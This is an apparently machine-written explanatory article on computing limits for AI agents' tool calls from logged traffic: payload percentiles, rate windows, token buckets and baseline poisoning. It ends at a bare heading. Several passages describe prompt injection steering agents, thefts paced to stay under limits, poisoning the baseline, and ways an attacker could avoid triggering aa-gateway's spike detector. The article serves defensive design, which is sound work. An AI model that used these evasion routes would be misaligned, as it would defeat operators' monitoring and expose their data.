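# Setting limits on AI agents' tool calls from logged traffic: percentiles, medians and baseline poisoning

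## What is a threshold on an agent's tool calls, and where can its number come from?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending emails, querying databases, editing files or moving money. The model itself only produces text, so it acts by writing a structured request, known as a tool call, that names an outside function (the tool) and supplies its arguments. Other software then carries out the request. A threshold on tool calls is a number that triggers a response when a measurement of one call, or a count of calls, exceeds it. For example, an operator might refuse any email larger than 50 kilobytes, or any database query after the thirtieth in a minute.

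Web services capped how often customers could call them long before AI agents existed. But agents work at machine speed, and people other than the user can steer them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them as though the user had written them. A cap on the size and number of tool calls can limit the damage, but it doesn't prevent the attack. Picking the number is hard. The agent's past calls are an obvious source, but an attacker who can steer the agent can also cause some of those calls.

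### The path of one call

An agent that emails customers for a sales team might call a tool named `send_email`, with the recipient, subject and body as arguments. Such calls usually use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting language models to tools. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes it as a de facto standard. The program that offers the tools is an MCP server. The operator can place a gateway between the agent and the server, which is a program that the calls have to pass through. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven gateways, including LiteLLM and Amazon's AgentCore.

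Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, sets out the checks a gateway runs on a tool call. The gateway checks the tool's name against a list of forbidden tools, and then against a list of permitted ones if the operator has written one. If the tool is on a list of sensitive tools, the gateway asks for approval and refuses the call unless it gets it. It then counts the call against the agent's rate limit. The gateway forwards only calls that pass all these checks to the server, and it inspects the tool's response separately on the way back.

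Whatever the outcome, the gateway writes a log entry. In Microsoft's draft, the entry holds the time, the agent's identifier, the tool's name, the arguments, the decision and the reason for it. An operator can use these entries to count calls per minute and measure each call's payload (the data it carries), here as the size of its arguments in bytes. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a gateway for agents that run on a developer's own machine. Its log records the time, the decision and the tool or command, which is enough to count calls but not, in general, to measure their size. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) advises against keeping full payloads in the audit log, because the log would then hold the sensitive data too. An operator who follows that advice and later wants a size limit has to record the byte count in a separate field. The log also includes refused calls,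 so anyone who computes a limit from it has to decide whether to include them.

### What the limits contain, and what gets past them

A payload ceiling is a threshold on the size of a single call. A server that follows Microsoft's draft rejects any call whose arguments exceed 1,048,576 bytes (1 MB). A rate limit is a threshold on the number of calls in a period. A cumulative budget is a threshold on the total calls, bytes or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) over a whole task, session or day. In *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, the gateway allows at most 400 tool calls and 100 calls to the model in one run of a task. A rate limit can still allow a large total, since an agent that never exceeds 30 calls a minute can make 43,200 in a day.

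Zhu and colleagues give the rate limit as a formula. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of requests that the gateway has accepted from one credential at one network address during the *W* seconds before time *t*. The gateway admits a new request at time *t* only if

*N*(*t*) < *L*.

OpenPort's reference software uses *W* = 60 and *L* = 240. Zhu and colleagues call this a fixed-window rule, though most engineers would call a window that reaches back from each request a sliding one. A true fixed window restarts at set times, so it can let through nearly twice the limit in a short burst around a restart. The check comes before any tool runs, and a refused agent should get a standard "too many requests" error, preferably with a waiting time. OpenPort requires the limit per credential and address. Separate quotas per tool are optional, but Zhu and colleagues recommend them so that operations that use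 more resources get smaller allowances.

When a call crosses a threshold, the gateway can block it, hold it until the agent reconsiders it or a person approves it, or let it run and flag it for review. Flagging prevents nothing by itself, but it doesn't interrupt ordinary work. AgentWall and OpenPort both choose which calls to hold by the type of action, not by a number. AgentWall asks the user, and OpenPort by default turns any request that would change data into a draft for a human operator to approve. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) attaches a hold to numerical thresholds and requires the agent to reconsider the call.

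All of these limits address harm that grows with volume. One aim of OpenPort's rate limits is to keep a thief with a stolen key from rapidly copying out data. A payload ceiling forces the thief to split the data across many calls, a rate limit slows those calls, and only a budget caps the total. How much this helps depends on the numbers chosen. Microsoft's draft has a default rate limit of 100 calls in 300 seconds. An agent that stayed just inside both that limit and the 1 MB ceiling could send out about 30 gigabytes a day, which would be a very large theft for most businesses.

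Runaway loops are easier to catch than attacks, because an agent that repeats a failing call or polls endlessly for a result is not trying to stay under the limit. Some actions are harmful only when repeated. Du and colleagues describe a planted log entry that keeps inducing an agent to restart a service. The policy permits each restart, but together the restarts keep the service down.

A size limit does not stop a small harmful call. The database command `DROP TABLE users`, which deletes a table of user accounts, is 16 bytes long, and a secret key fits easily into a short email. AgentWall blocks the database command because its text matches a forbidden pattern. A call's size is also a poor guide to how much work it causes. Asking a tool for 1,000 images instead of 10 adds only two bytes to the request.

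A threshold can also block legitimate work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls within seconds as agents call other agents, and that a limiter that counts requests per user can't throttle these calls without blocking legitimate work. Ordinary web gateways can't easily distinguish legitimate calls from harmful ones because, according to *Agent-First Tool API*, they have no information about how risky a tool is or whether an action needs approval.

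### Four sources for the number

The simplest source for a threshold is the operator's judgement. Aravind tested AgentWall with a configured limit of 30 command-execution calls in 60 seconds. A script issued 35 calls in a row, and the gateway allowed the first 30 and refused the last five. This test, one of 14 in Aravind's own benchmark, shows that the counter works but not that 30 is a good limit, since a limit of 300 would have passed a similar test with 305 calls. Other designs use quite different limits.

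| Design | Limit | What the gateway counts | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWall (Aravind) | 30 calls in 60 s | calls to one tool | 30 |
| OpenPort (Zhu and colleagues) | 240 requests in 60 s | requests from one credential at one address | 240 |
| MCP Security Gateway (Microsoft) | 100 calls in 300 s | calls by one agent | 20 |

The loosest and strictest limits differ by a factor of twelve. The comparison is rough because the designs count different things, but it suggests that there is no settled view of what a normal rate is. The protocol's specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls but gives no figure. Companies that sell access to language models also choose the limits they set on requests to the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's published limits run from 50 requests a minute for its lowest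 tier of customers to 4,000 for its highest numbered tier. Those limits depend on the customer's tier, not on what the particular agent is doing.

One advantage of judgement is that an operator may know things no measurement would reveal, for instance that nobody in the sales team ever has a reason to export more than a hundred customer records.

A second source is the server's capacity. In *AEGIS*, Priya, Taylor and Araujo (2026) raise a tool's parameters until calls begin to fail, then set the limit at the highest value that keeps the error rate within a tolerance. They built a test server that returns small pictures from a standard image collection. Over 118 runs of about eight minutes each, they varied the number of pictures per request (1, 10, 50, 80 or 100) and the number of simultaneous users (from 10 to 1,000). Requests for 10 pictures kept the error rate below the tolerance of 0.1%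 at every level of load, so they set the limit at 10. The next value they tried was 50, so the server's true limit could lie anywhere between 10 and 50.

Priya and colleagues then simulated abuse, with 200 users each asking for 1,000 pictures at once. All 200 requests succeeded with the limit, compared with 4 without it. It's unclear what counts as success, because all 200 requests were above the limit and AEGIS rejects such requests; perhaps a prompt refusal counts. The result is decent evidence that the limit kept this one server responsive. It has no bearing on theft, because a capacity limit marks the point where the machine is overloaded, and a powerful machine can return an entire customer database without reaching that point. The method also doesn't cover floods of small requests, which Priya and colleagues exclude from their threat model.

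The user's request can also supply a number. If the user asks for at most three emails, or for transfers of no more than $200 each, software can turn those words into limits for that task. Du and colleagues do this with a language model that reads the request. Such a limit fits the task better than any general figure could, but the request must be genuine, which Du and colleagues assume, and it must contain a number. A request to "sort out the overdue invoices" doesn't indicate how many database queries that should take.

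The remaining source is observed traffic, which is useful mostly for practical reasons. The gateway already keeps the log, and computed limits can differ by tool without anyone having to consider each tool individually. Priya and colleagues collected 937 tools from 56 servers and judged that 441 of them had at least one parameter that could cause excessive resource use. Few operators would carefully set 441 limits by hand, and load tests like those in AEGIS take from several hours to several days. So the operator chooses an observation window, perhaps two weeks, treats the calls logged in it as the baseline, and computes the threshold from that baseline. Du and colleagues use past runs in this way for quantities that a request leaves unstated, such as the total number of calls.

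Anyone who can cause tool calls during the observation window supplies part of the baseline data. This could be a thief with a stolen key or the author of a web page with hidden instructions. Baseline poisoning means adding calls to the baseline that make the threshold wrong. An attacker can do this unintentionally, since an attack already under way when the window opens has the same effect.

The other sources have their own weaknesses, but tool calls can't corrupt them directly. To move AgentWall's 30, an attacker has to edit a configuration file or mislead the operator. To move the limit of 10 pictures, the attacker has to tamper with a load test that runs before deployment, and to move a limit of three emails, the attacker has to tamper with the user's request. An operator who checks last month's log before making a "judgement" is still using traffic informally, and takes on its weakness.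 *Bounded Autonomy* offers a cleaner compromise for its cap on tokens. The cap comes from separate validation tasks and stays frozen during the final tests, so the calls under test can't shift it.

### Percentile and median

Computing a threshold from a baseline means reducing many calls to one number. Suppose the log holds nine calls to `send_email`, with these payloads in bytes, sorted by size:

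210, 340, 400, 520, 600, 750, 900, 1,800, 12,000

The median is the middle value, 600, with four calls below it and four above. A percentile is the value that a given percentage of the logged calls do not exceed, so the median is the 50th percentile. A common way to find a percentile's position in the sorted log is to multiply the number of calls by the percentage and round up. For the 75th percentile, 9 × 0.75 = 6.75, so it is the seventh value, 900. For the 99th percentile, or p99, 9 × 0.99 = 8.91, so it is the ninth value, 12,000. Under this convention, p99 is the largest value in any log with fewer than 100 calls.

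A payload ceiling at the median would stop four of these nine emails, so a rule that starts from the median has to add a margin. A ceiling at ten times the median, 6,000 bytes, would still stop the largest email, which is 12,000 bytes and may be only a monthly report. A ceiling at p99 lets all nine through. If the largest email were instead a theft of 1,200,000 bytes, the median would still be 600, but p99 would be 1,200,000, and a ceiling at p99 would let the same theft through again.

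## How is a payload ceiling computed from logged calls?

To compute a payload ceiling, an operator records the size of every call for a while, groups calls that should be similar, takes a high percentile of the sizes in each group and adds some headroom. The arithmetic is easy, but it gives a result even when a group mixes calls to two unrelated tools. So most of the work is deciding what to measure and which calls to group together.

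### What to log and which size to measure

The log needs one row per call, with the time, the agent and its version, the tool, the type of task, the destination, the gateway's decision, the outcome and the size. Monitoring products already collect most of these fields. The platform in *BekchiAI* (2026) stores each session as linked events, which record each tool call's name, arguments and whether it succeeded, as well as every web host the agent contacts. Size is the field most likely to be missing. Traefik's *MCP Gateway*, for example, leaves arguments out of its traces unless the operator opts in, so the gateway has to count the bytes as the call passes through.

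Refused calls should stay in the log with a label. If the gateway refused a call because the tool was forbidden, the operator can leave it out of the baseline, since its size isn't evidence about ordinary work. Calls refused for exceeding an older ceiling should be included, because without them the baseline contains nothing above that ceiling and the new percentile comes out too low. *agentnorm*, a small open-source library that learns an agent's normal behaviour from past runs, also records failed calls, since repeated failures can be a sign of trouble. For a size limit, though, ten retries of the same message should probably count once.

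For a tool that sends or writes data, the natural measure is the size of the arguments. ARMO, a security company, describes a message to an approved destination that looks routine until someone compares its size and shape with everything the agent has sent before. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) likewise applies its byte ceiling to write payloads. An attached file included in the arguments is usually encoded as base64 text, which is a third larger than the file. If the arguments hold only a file path, a 60-byte call can send a 5 MB file, so the gateway has to look up the file's size or the ceiling will miss the calls that carry the most data.

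For a tool that reads data, the size of the result matters more than the size of the request, because a 40-byte query can return a whole table. Honovich makes a similar point about cost in *Every LLM Tool Call Needs an Output Budget*, noting that a short request can become a huge one when tools return verbose objects, metadata and logs. The number of records is often a better measure of theft than bytes, since ten thousand email addresses take up less space than a few scanned contracts. A gateway can check a result only after the tool has run, so it can still withhold the data from the agent but can't undo a write.

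Many systems also shorten long results. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) replaces any response above its cap with a preview that states the original length. The baseline should use that original length. Otherwise every long result appears to be about as long as the cap, and the percentile can't rise above the cap.

### Which calls to group together

Different tools need different ceilings. Suppose an agent has sent 10,000 messages of up to 40 KB and uploaded 100 files of between 50 KB and 1 MB. If all 10,100 calls are pooled, p99 is the 9,999th smallest payload, which is the second-largest message. A ceiling at that size would stop every upload and only one message. If the agent had uploaded 10,000 files instead, p99 would be the size of a large file, perhaps 900 KB. That ceiling would stop 200 uploads, but a thief could send 900 KB in a single message, more than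 twenty times the size of the largest ordinary one.

Zuplo, which sells a gateway, reports the same problem with response times, where averaging a 20-millisecond status check with a 1,200-millisecond report gives a number that describes neither. *AI Engineering Patterns* recommends a separate size limit for each tool because a global maximum blocks tools that legitimately return bulk data, and the agent may then invent the missing data.

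Different agents can also use the same tool for different jobs. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate policy for each combination of agent and tool. A research assistant might use a file-reading tool for office documents, while an IT support agent uses it for system configuration. agentnorm also starts a new baseline when an agent's version changes, since a new prompt or model can change what is normal. It never mixes calls by people with calls by agents.

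Setting separate thresholds for each task category seems to help a little. When Du and colleagues replaced them with one policy for a whole domain, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 6.4% to 7.5% on one benchmark and from 1.4% to 2.1% on another. The second increase is smaller than the margin of error they report for that benchmark.

For tools that send data out, it also helps to group calls by destination. If colleagues exchange long reports but customers get short replies, a shared ceiling lets the agent send a long report to a stranger. Two groups, addresses inside the organisation and all others, probably give most of the benefit.

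Every split leaves less data per group. Five agents, four task types and ten destinations make 200 groups, so a log of 10,000 calls has an average of 50 per group. When a group is too small, the operator can use the ceiling of a wider group. Du and colleagues apply the highest threshold of any category to requests that match none. This avoids interrupting unusual work, but an attacker who could get a task misclassified as matching none would also get that threshold.

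### From sorted sizes to a ceiling

The rule that gave 12,000 bytes as the p99 of the nine emails is called the nearest-rank percentile. For *n* sorted sizes, it puts the *k*th percentile at position

*r* = ⌈*n* × *k*/100⌉,

where the brackets mean "round up". The result is always the size of a real call. Much statistical software uses linear interpolation by default, which computes the position

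*h* = 1 + (*n* − 1) × *k*/100

and, if *h* is not a whole number, takes a value proportionally between the two neighbouring calls. For the nine emails, *h* = 1 + 8 × 0.99 = 8.92, so p99 lies 92% of the way from 1,800 to 12,000, at 11,184 bytes. No email had that size, and a ceiling there would stop the largest email if the agent sent it again. In a large log the two methods give almost the same answer.

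A larger example shows what typical ceilings look like. Suppose the log holds 10,000 calls to a message-sending tool, and the sizes are log-normal, which means that their natural logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal curve. Let the median be 2 KB and the standard deviation of the logarithms be 1. Most messages are then within a factor of three of 2 KB, but a few are far larger. If *z* is the number of standard deviations above the centre of a normal curve below which *k*% of its values lie, the *k*th percentile is

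*P* = 2 KB × e^*z*.

| Percentile | *z* | Size | Ordinary calls above it, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p50 (median) | 0 | 2 KB | 5,000 |
| p95 | 1.645 | 10.4 KB | 500 |
| p99 | 2.326 | 20.5 KB | 100 |
| p99.9 | 3.090 | 44 KB | 10 |

An operator can use the last column to choose the percentile. If the log covers two weeks, a ceiling at p95 would stop about 36 ordinary messages a day, p99 about seven, and p99.9 fewer than one. An operator who can tolerate one false stop a day, out of about 714 messages, would use 1 − 1/714, or roughly p99.86. The agentnorm library also starts from a tolerated false-alarm rate, which the operator sets and the library divides among its five detectors, so a limit of 1% of runs leaves 0.2% for each.

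Du and colleagues use the 95th percentile by default. They also tried the 80th percentile and the maximum, and attack success changed by at most 0.4 percentage points on either of two benchmarks. This is weak evidence about payload ceilings because their thresholds apply to totals over a whole run, and on one of the benchmarks, adding the thresholds to their other controls did not change attack success.

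Headroom is a factor that multiplies the percentile to allow for ordinary calls somewhat larger than those in the log. In the example, adding 5% headroom to p99 reduces the false stops from 100 to about 88 per 10,000 messages, and doubling p99 reduces them to about 13. The doubled ceiling, 41 KB, is close to p99.9, which takes far more calls to estimate than p99. Doubling the ceiling also lets a thief send twice as much data per call.

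### How many calls are enough?

The nearest-rank p99 of a log with fewer than 100 calls is the largest call, as with the nine emails. The operator at least wants that call to exceed the true p99, the size that 99% of the tool's ordinary calls stay within in the long run. Otherwise the ceiling will block more than 1% of ordinary calls.

Each call has a 99% chance of falling at or below the true p99. If the calls are independent, the chance that all *n* of them do so is 0.99^*n*. To be 95% confident that at least one is larger, the operator needs

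0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1,

which means 299 calls. For p95 the same calculation gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, or 59 calls, and for p99.9 it gives 2,995.

agentnorm has a lower standard. For its 0.2% share it asks for at least 500 past runs, and with fewer it uses the largest value observed and warns that false alarms will exceed the budget. Among 500 runs, one would expect a single run above the true threshold, but there is still a 37% chance (0.998^500) of having none. Reaching 95% confidence would take 1,497 runs.

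These minimums only guard against a ceiling that is too low, and they don't make it precise. In 95% of 50-call logs from the example distribution, the largest call would be between 9 and 53 KB, while the true p99 is 20.5 KB. With 500 calls, the 95% range for the nearest-rank p99 would be about 15 to 27 KB, and with 10,000 calls it would be 19 to 22 KB. An operator with only 50 calls could fit a log-normal curve and read p99 from it, which narrows the range to roughly 12 to 35 KB, but only if the sizes are log-normal.

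Real calls are also not independent. An agent that sends the same newsletter to 299 customers produces 299 rows but only one observation of how large its messages get. Abaev and colleagues built their policies from 60 runs of each application and allowed values up to twice the learned limit. Even so, four of 80 ordinary test runs failed because their inputs or processing times were too long.

The length of the observation window therefore depends more on the agent than on a fixed number of days. ARMO suggests 7 to 14 days, but an agent that sends 20 messages a day needs 15 days to reach 299 messages. Ben Naim (2026), in *Runtime-Derived Least Privilege for AI Agents*, suggests waiting until new kinds of behaviour become rare, for example fewer than one a day. He expects a stable agent to settle within a week, while a coding agent may not settle within a month. For payload sizes, the operator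 could recompute p99 each day and stop once it barely changes.

### Heavy tails and tools with two typical sizes

The example log has a heavy tail, meaning very large calls are much more common than they would be under a normal curve. The ceiling therefore depends strongly on how spread out the sizes are. If the standard deviation of the logarithms were 1.5 instead of 1, the median would still be 2 KB, but p99 would rise from 20.5 KB to about 66 KB.

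A heavy tail also lets unusually large messages pass under the ceiling. A message ten times the median is 20 KB, which p99 allows. The same effect appears for result sizes in agentnorm's own tests on synthetic runs. With a 1% false-alarm budget, agentnorm caught a single result ten times its usual size in 4.8% of runs, and one a hundred times its usual size in 69.3%.

Some tools have two typical payload sizes, and a percentile can fall at the boundary between them. Suppose a tool sends 9,500 notes of up to 5 KB and 500 reports of at least 200 KB. The nearest-rank p95 is the 9,500th-smallest value, which is the largest note, so the ceiling is 5 KB. If one of the 10,000 calls had sent a report instead of a note, the ceiling would be at least 200 KB, which is at least 40 times as high.

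The two humps are easy to see when the sizes are charted on a logarithmic scale. The best remedy is to find the field that separates them, such as destination or task type, and compute a ceiling for each group. Abaev and colleagues automate something similar by clustering calls with similar content and attributes, then learning numeric limits for each cluster. Splitting by size alone doesn't work, because a stolen 200 KB file would then count as an ordinary report.

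### The formulas in published tools

Some tools use a preset ceiling instead of computing one from logged calls. The software library *forge-guardrails 0.1.1* limits the text an agent writes in a single call to 64 KiB by default, about three times the p99 of the example log.

Other tools derive limits from logged behaviour, mostly with simpler formulas than a percentile. Waxell's *Policy Recommendations* describes a commercial product that needs only five or ten runs. It recommends a limit of twice the average over the past seven days and reports an anomaly at three times the average. mcpkernel flags a value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average, after as few as five observations. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection* compares hourly call counts with three times their average.

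Abaev and colleagues use the smallest and largest values in each cluster, with slack of a factor of two. Praetor, an agent firewall summarised in Ciprian's *Behavioral Firewalls for AI Agents*, does the same with 5% slack. Ciprian reports that Praetor caused 2.0% of ordinary tasks to fail at its default settings, mostly because legitimate arguments fell outside the widened ranges.

None of these tools computes a percentile of the bytes in a single call, but we can still apply their rules to the sizes in the example log and compare the results.

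| Design | What it limits | Rule | Ceiling on the example log | Ordinary messages stopped, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waxell | tokens, cost, duration, steps | 2 × average | 6.6 KB | 1,160 |
| Du and colleagues | calls and tokens per run | p95 | 10.4 KB | 500 |
| mcpkernel | call counts and rates | average + 2.5 standard deviations | 14.1 KB | 250 |
| agentnorm | data returned in a run, among others | quantile from a budget, here p99.8 | 35.6 KB | 20 |
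| Praetor (Ciprian) | numeric arguments | largest value + 5% | about 95 KB | fewer than 1 |
| Abaev and colleagues | tokens and times | 2 × largest value | about 180 KB | fewer than 1 |

The comparison is a bit unfair to Waxell and mcpkernel, because totals over a run probably vary less than the sizes of single messages. But it shows why averages are a poor basis for a payload ceiling. In a normal distribution, about 0.6% of values lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.5% in the example log.

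A limit based on the largest logged value can only rise as the log grows. In the example distribution, the largest of 10,000 messages is typically around 90 KB, and the largest of 100,000 is around 150 KB. The p99 stays near 20.5 KB however long the operator collects data.

### Mining permissions from the same logs

Computer security has an older practice of learning rules from logs, called policy mining. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) describes the standard problem. The input is a set of log entries, each with a user, a resource, an operation and a time, along with attributes such as the user's department and the resource's sensitivity. The output is a short list of rules, such as "managers in the finance department may read budgets". A good list permits every logged access and no others, with as few and as simple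 rules as possible. Finding the best list is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Policy mining determines which actions to permit, while a payload ceiling limits their size. The log entries that Kumar and colleagues describe don't include size, so the mined rules could let an agent email a customer but couldn't limit how much it sends. The two methods also treat unusual entries differently. Policy mining normally grants a permission after a single logged access, unless the operator sets a minimum frequency, whereas a p99 ceiling doesn't depend on how large the top 1% of calls are.

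Payload ceilings and folder access rules both have to allow for legitimate calls that the log does not contain. Ben Naim gives the example of an agent that has read files from one storage folder. A rule that permits only that folder breaks when someone renames it, so he recommends permitting any folder with the same prefix. Similarly, adding headroom to a payload ceiling allows for legitimate calls larger than those in the log.

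Abaev and colleagues learn numeric limits and text patterns from the same log. Their published example for a file-reading tool has a limit of 9,318 input tokens and a text pattern for permitted file paths. More data helped the text patterns. For a file-writing tool, the pattern from 10 runs accepted any text, while the patterns from 60 runs were much narrower. A numeric range based on the largest value can only get wider as data is added.

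A person still needs to check learned permissions. The file-reading pattern printed by Abaev and colleagues has a last alternative that matches any text file whose path contains no spaces, so it doesn't restrict the agent to text files in two folders, as they say it does. Kumar and colleagues built LANTERN, which uses a language model to translate mined rules into plain language so that managers can check them. A payload ceiling needs no translation, because someone who knows the sales team can judge whether 20.5 KB per email is a sensible limit.

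## How are rate limits and cumulative budgets computed from logged calls?

To set a rate limit, an operator has to choose a period, count the logged calls in each period of that length, and derive the limit from the counts. A payload ceiling needs no such period, because each call has its own size. Because agents work in bursts, the rate limit depends heavily on the chosen period and on how the operator treats idle time.

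### Bursts and idle time

An agent usually sends its next request as soon as it has processed the last response. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites logs in which the median gap between an agent's requests to its model is near zero, compared with two to five seconds for people. After a run of requests, the agent waits for someone. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed one day of logs from a deployed coding agent, with 35,037 sessions, and found that the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime executing. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight.

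An agent's average call rate depends on whether it includes time spent waiting for the user. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 432,510 tool calls from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. While working on a request, the agents averaged 10.8 calls in 4.3 minutes, or 2.5 a minute. Over whole sessions, including the waiting time, they averaged 101 calls in 8.2 hours, or 0.2 a minute.

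Percentiles have the same problem. Suppose an agent processes support tickets every two hours. In each run it makes 30 calls in the first minute and 10 in each of the next four, evenly spaced within each minute. That is 70 calls per run and 840 a day, all within 60 active minutes. If the operator counts the calls in all 1,440 minutes of the day, 95.8% of the counts are zero. The p95 is therefore zero calls per minute, and a limit set at zero would block every call. The p99 is 10, which would refuse about 20 of the 30 calls in the first minute of every run. If the operator counts only the active minutes, the p95 is 30, which would allow every call. To get the same limit from the full day, the operator would need about the p99.2, because only 12 of the 1,440 minutes have 30 calls.

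Formulas that assume independent calls also fail. The most common one, the Poisson distribution, describes events that arrive at random at a constant average rate. The ticket agent averages 0.58 calls a minute over the day. If its calls followed a Poisson distribution, it would make more than four calls in a minute about once every two days, but it makes at least ten in every active minute. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) reports that real requests to language models also depart from the Poisson pattern, with sudden spikes followed by lulls.

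Simulated logs may be too regular to use instead. *ProAgentBench* (2026) scores burstiness from the gaps between events. If μ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps, the score is

*B* = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ),

which is about 0 for Poisson arrivals and approaches 1 when many short gaps alternate with a few very long ones. People's real use of language models scored 0.787, while timings that a language model generated scored only 0.166. The ticket agent would score 0.78.

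Bursts also reduce the amount of independent data. Two weeks of logs from the ticket agent contain 840 active minutes, but these come from only 168 runs, and a run with many tickets is likely to be busy throughout. If the operator wants 299 independent observations, the minimum for a p99 payload ceiling, it makes more sense to count runs rather than minutes, and 299 runs take 25 days.

### Choosing and measuring the period

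The ticket agent makes 840 calls every day, with at most 30 in any minute and 70 in any hour. A limit of 30 calls a minute would never interrupt it, but would permit 51 times as many calls a day as it makes. A limit of 70 calls an hour would permit only twice as many, but a thief could make all 70 of an hour's calls in a few seconds. Many operators will therefore want both a short-period limit to control speed and a long-period limit to control the total. Zuplo recommends a generous limit per minute and a tighter one per hour for agents that converse with people.

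The operator should count logged calls the same way the gateway will count live ones, whether with fixed or sliding windows. Suppose the ticket agent starts each run 30 seconds past the minute. Fixed one-minute windows would split the opening burst, and the busiest window would contain 20 calls. If the gateway then enforced a limit of 20 with a sliding window, it would refuse about ten calls in every run. To compute a limit for a sliding window, the operator has to slide the same window over the log and record the count at each call.

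### The token bucket

A token bucket sets separate limits on bursts and on the long-run rate. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on computer networks, describes a bucket that holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens per unit of time. (These tokens are permits, not the word fragments that models read.) Each call removes one token. An idle agent can save up at most *b* tokens, because any added to a full bucket are lost. If less than one token is left when a call arrives, the gateway can delay the call, refuse it, or mark it and let it through.

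In any period of length *T*, the agent can use at most the *b* tokens already in the bucket plus the *rT* tokens that arrive during the period. So

calls in time *T* ≤ *b* + *rT*.

With *b* = 50 and *r* = 10 per minute, the agent can make at most 60 calls in a minute and 50 + 10 × 60 = 650 in an hour. A sliding window that allows 60 calls a minute has the same one-minute maximum but permits 3,600 in an hour. A fixed window with that limit also permits 3,600 in an hour, and can let through nearly 120 in a few seconds around a window reset.

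The Tor Project's *Network background* gives the longest a burst can last as *b*/(*M* − *r*), where *M* is a steady rate higher than *r*. If the agent makes 60 calls a minute, the full bucket in the example lasts 50/(60 − 10) = 1 minute. At 30 calls a minute, it lasts two and a half minutes, long enough for 75 calls.

### Fitting a bucket to logged bursts

*Token Bucket*, a short set of teaching notes, gives the example of a sender that repeatedly transmits 0.5 MB a second for two seconds, then 2 MB a second for one second. The sender averages 1 MB a second, so the refill rate *r* is 1 MB a second. In the fast second it sends 1 MB more than the refill, so the bucket size *b* is 1 MB.

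Real logs are less regular, but the operator can choose a value of *r* and replay the log to find the smallest *b* that would have let every call through. If the *i*th call arrived at time *t*ᵢ, the number of tokens missing from the bucket just after it is

*Lᵢ* = max(0, *Lᵢ*₋₁ − *r*(*tᵢ* − *tᵢ*₋₁)) + 1,

starting from *L*₀ = 0. The largest *L* in the log is the required *b*. The table gives the results for the ticket agent, rounded up to whole tokens.

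| Refill *r*, per minute | Smallest *b* | Most calls in an hour | Most calls in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 68 | 104 | 932 |
| 1 | 66 | 126 | 1,506 |
| 5 | 46 | 346 | 7,246 |
| 10 | 21 | 621 | 14,421 |
| 30 | 1 | 1,801 | 43,201 |

All five settings let through every logged call, but the highest daily maximum is 46 times the lowest. A slow refill with a large bucket best fits an agent that is idle most of the day. The refill rate has to be above the long-run average of 0.58 calls a minute, or the required bucket keeps growing as the log gets longer.

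The first setting lets a thief make 68 calls at once. The textbook chapter addresses this by applying two buckets, one with a small capacity to limit the peak rate and one with a large capacity to limit the average. If the ticket agent's calls must pass both the first and last settings in the table, a thief can make at most 31 calls in a minute and 932 in a day.

With real data, runs differ in size, and the largest *L* may come from a single unusual run. The operator can instead record the largest *L* in each run, take a high percentile of those values and add some headroom. Using one value per run also stops a long run from counting as hundreds of observations.

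### How aa-gateway detects a spike

Some gateways keep recomputing the normal rate as the agent works. An open-source example is Agent Assembly's *aa-gateway 0.0.1-beta.1*, a pre-release that Agent Assembly warns against using in production. It keeps the times of an agent's actions in a sliding window, one hour by default. It divides the time between the earliest and latest of those actions into 12 equal intervals, counts the actions in each, and computes the mean and standard deviation of the 12 counts, including zeros for idle intervals.

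According to comments in the code, the spike detector compares the count in the latest bucket with this baseline. The default multiplier is 3, which implies the rule

latest count > mean + 3 × standard deviation.

The default response to a spike is to pause the agent. In Agent Assembly's example, an agent jumps from 5 actions an hour to 200, which the rule should catch quickly. If the five earlier actions fell into different buckets, five actions in the latest bucket would trigger the rule, and at the new rate those take about a minute and a half.

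However, the latest bucket is one of the 12, so a spike raises the mean and standard deviation that the rule compares it with. Let the other 11 counts have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and let the latest count be *m* + *d*. The rule then requires

(11/12)*d* > 3 × √(11*s*²/12 + 11*d*²/144), which simplifies to *d* > √54 × *s* ≈ 7.3*s*.

So a threshold of three standard deviations equals more than seven when measured against only the earlier buckets. The latest count can never be more than √11, or about 3.3, standard deviations above the mean of all 12 buckets, so an operator who raised the multiplier to 3.5 to reduce false alarms would turn off the spike rule.

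Idle time causes another problem. The code divides only the time between the first and last actions in the window into 12 buckets, although its comments describe dividing the whole window. A bucket lasts about five minutes for an agent that has been active for an hour, and five seconds for one active for a minute. The ticket agent is silent for 115 minutes between runs, so its window is empty when each run starts and the gateway can compare the run only with itself. If an attacker made 600 calls in the first minute at a roughly steady pace, the buckets would fill about equally and the rule would probably find no spike. Another rule in aa-gateway pauses an agent that makes 50 identical calls in five minutes, but an attacker who reads a different customer's record each time wouldn't trigger it.

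A longer baseline with fixed periods avoids part of this problem. PromptGate's *Anomaly Alerts* describes a gateway that compares the call count in the latest five minutes with the counts for each five-minute period in the previous seven days. It sets the threshold from the median count and the typical distance from that median. This works for the ticket agent only if the gateway leaves out idle periods. If it counts them as zeros, the median and the typical distance are both zero, and every run triggers an alert.

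### Why limits on calls don't limit the total

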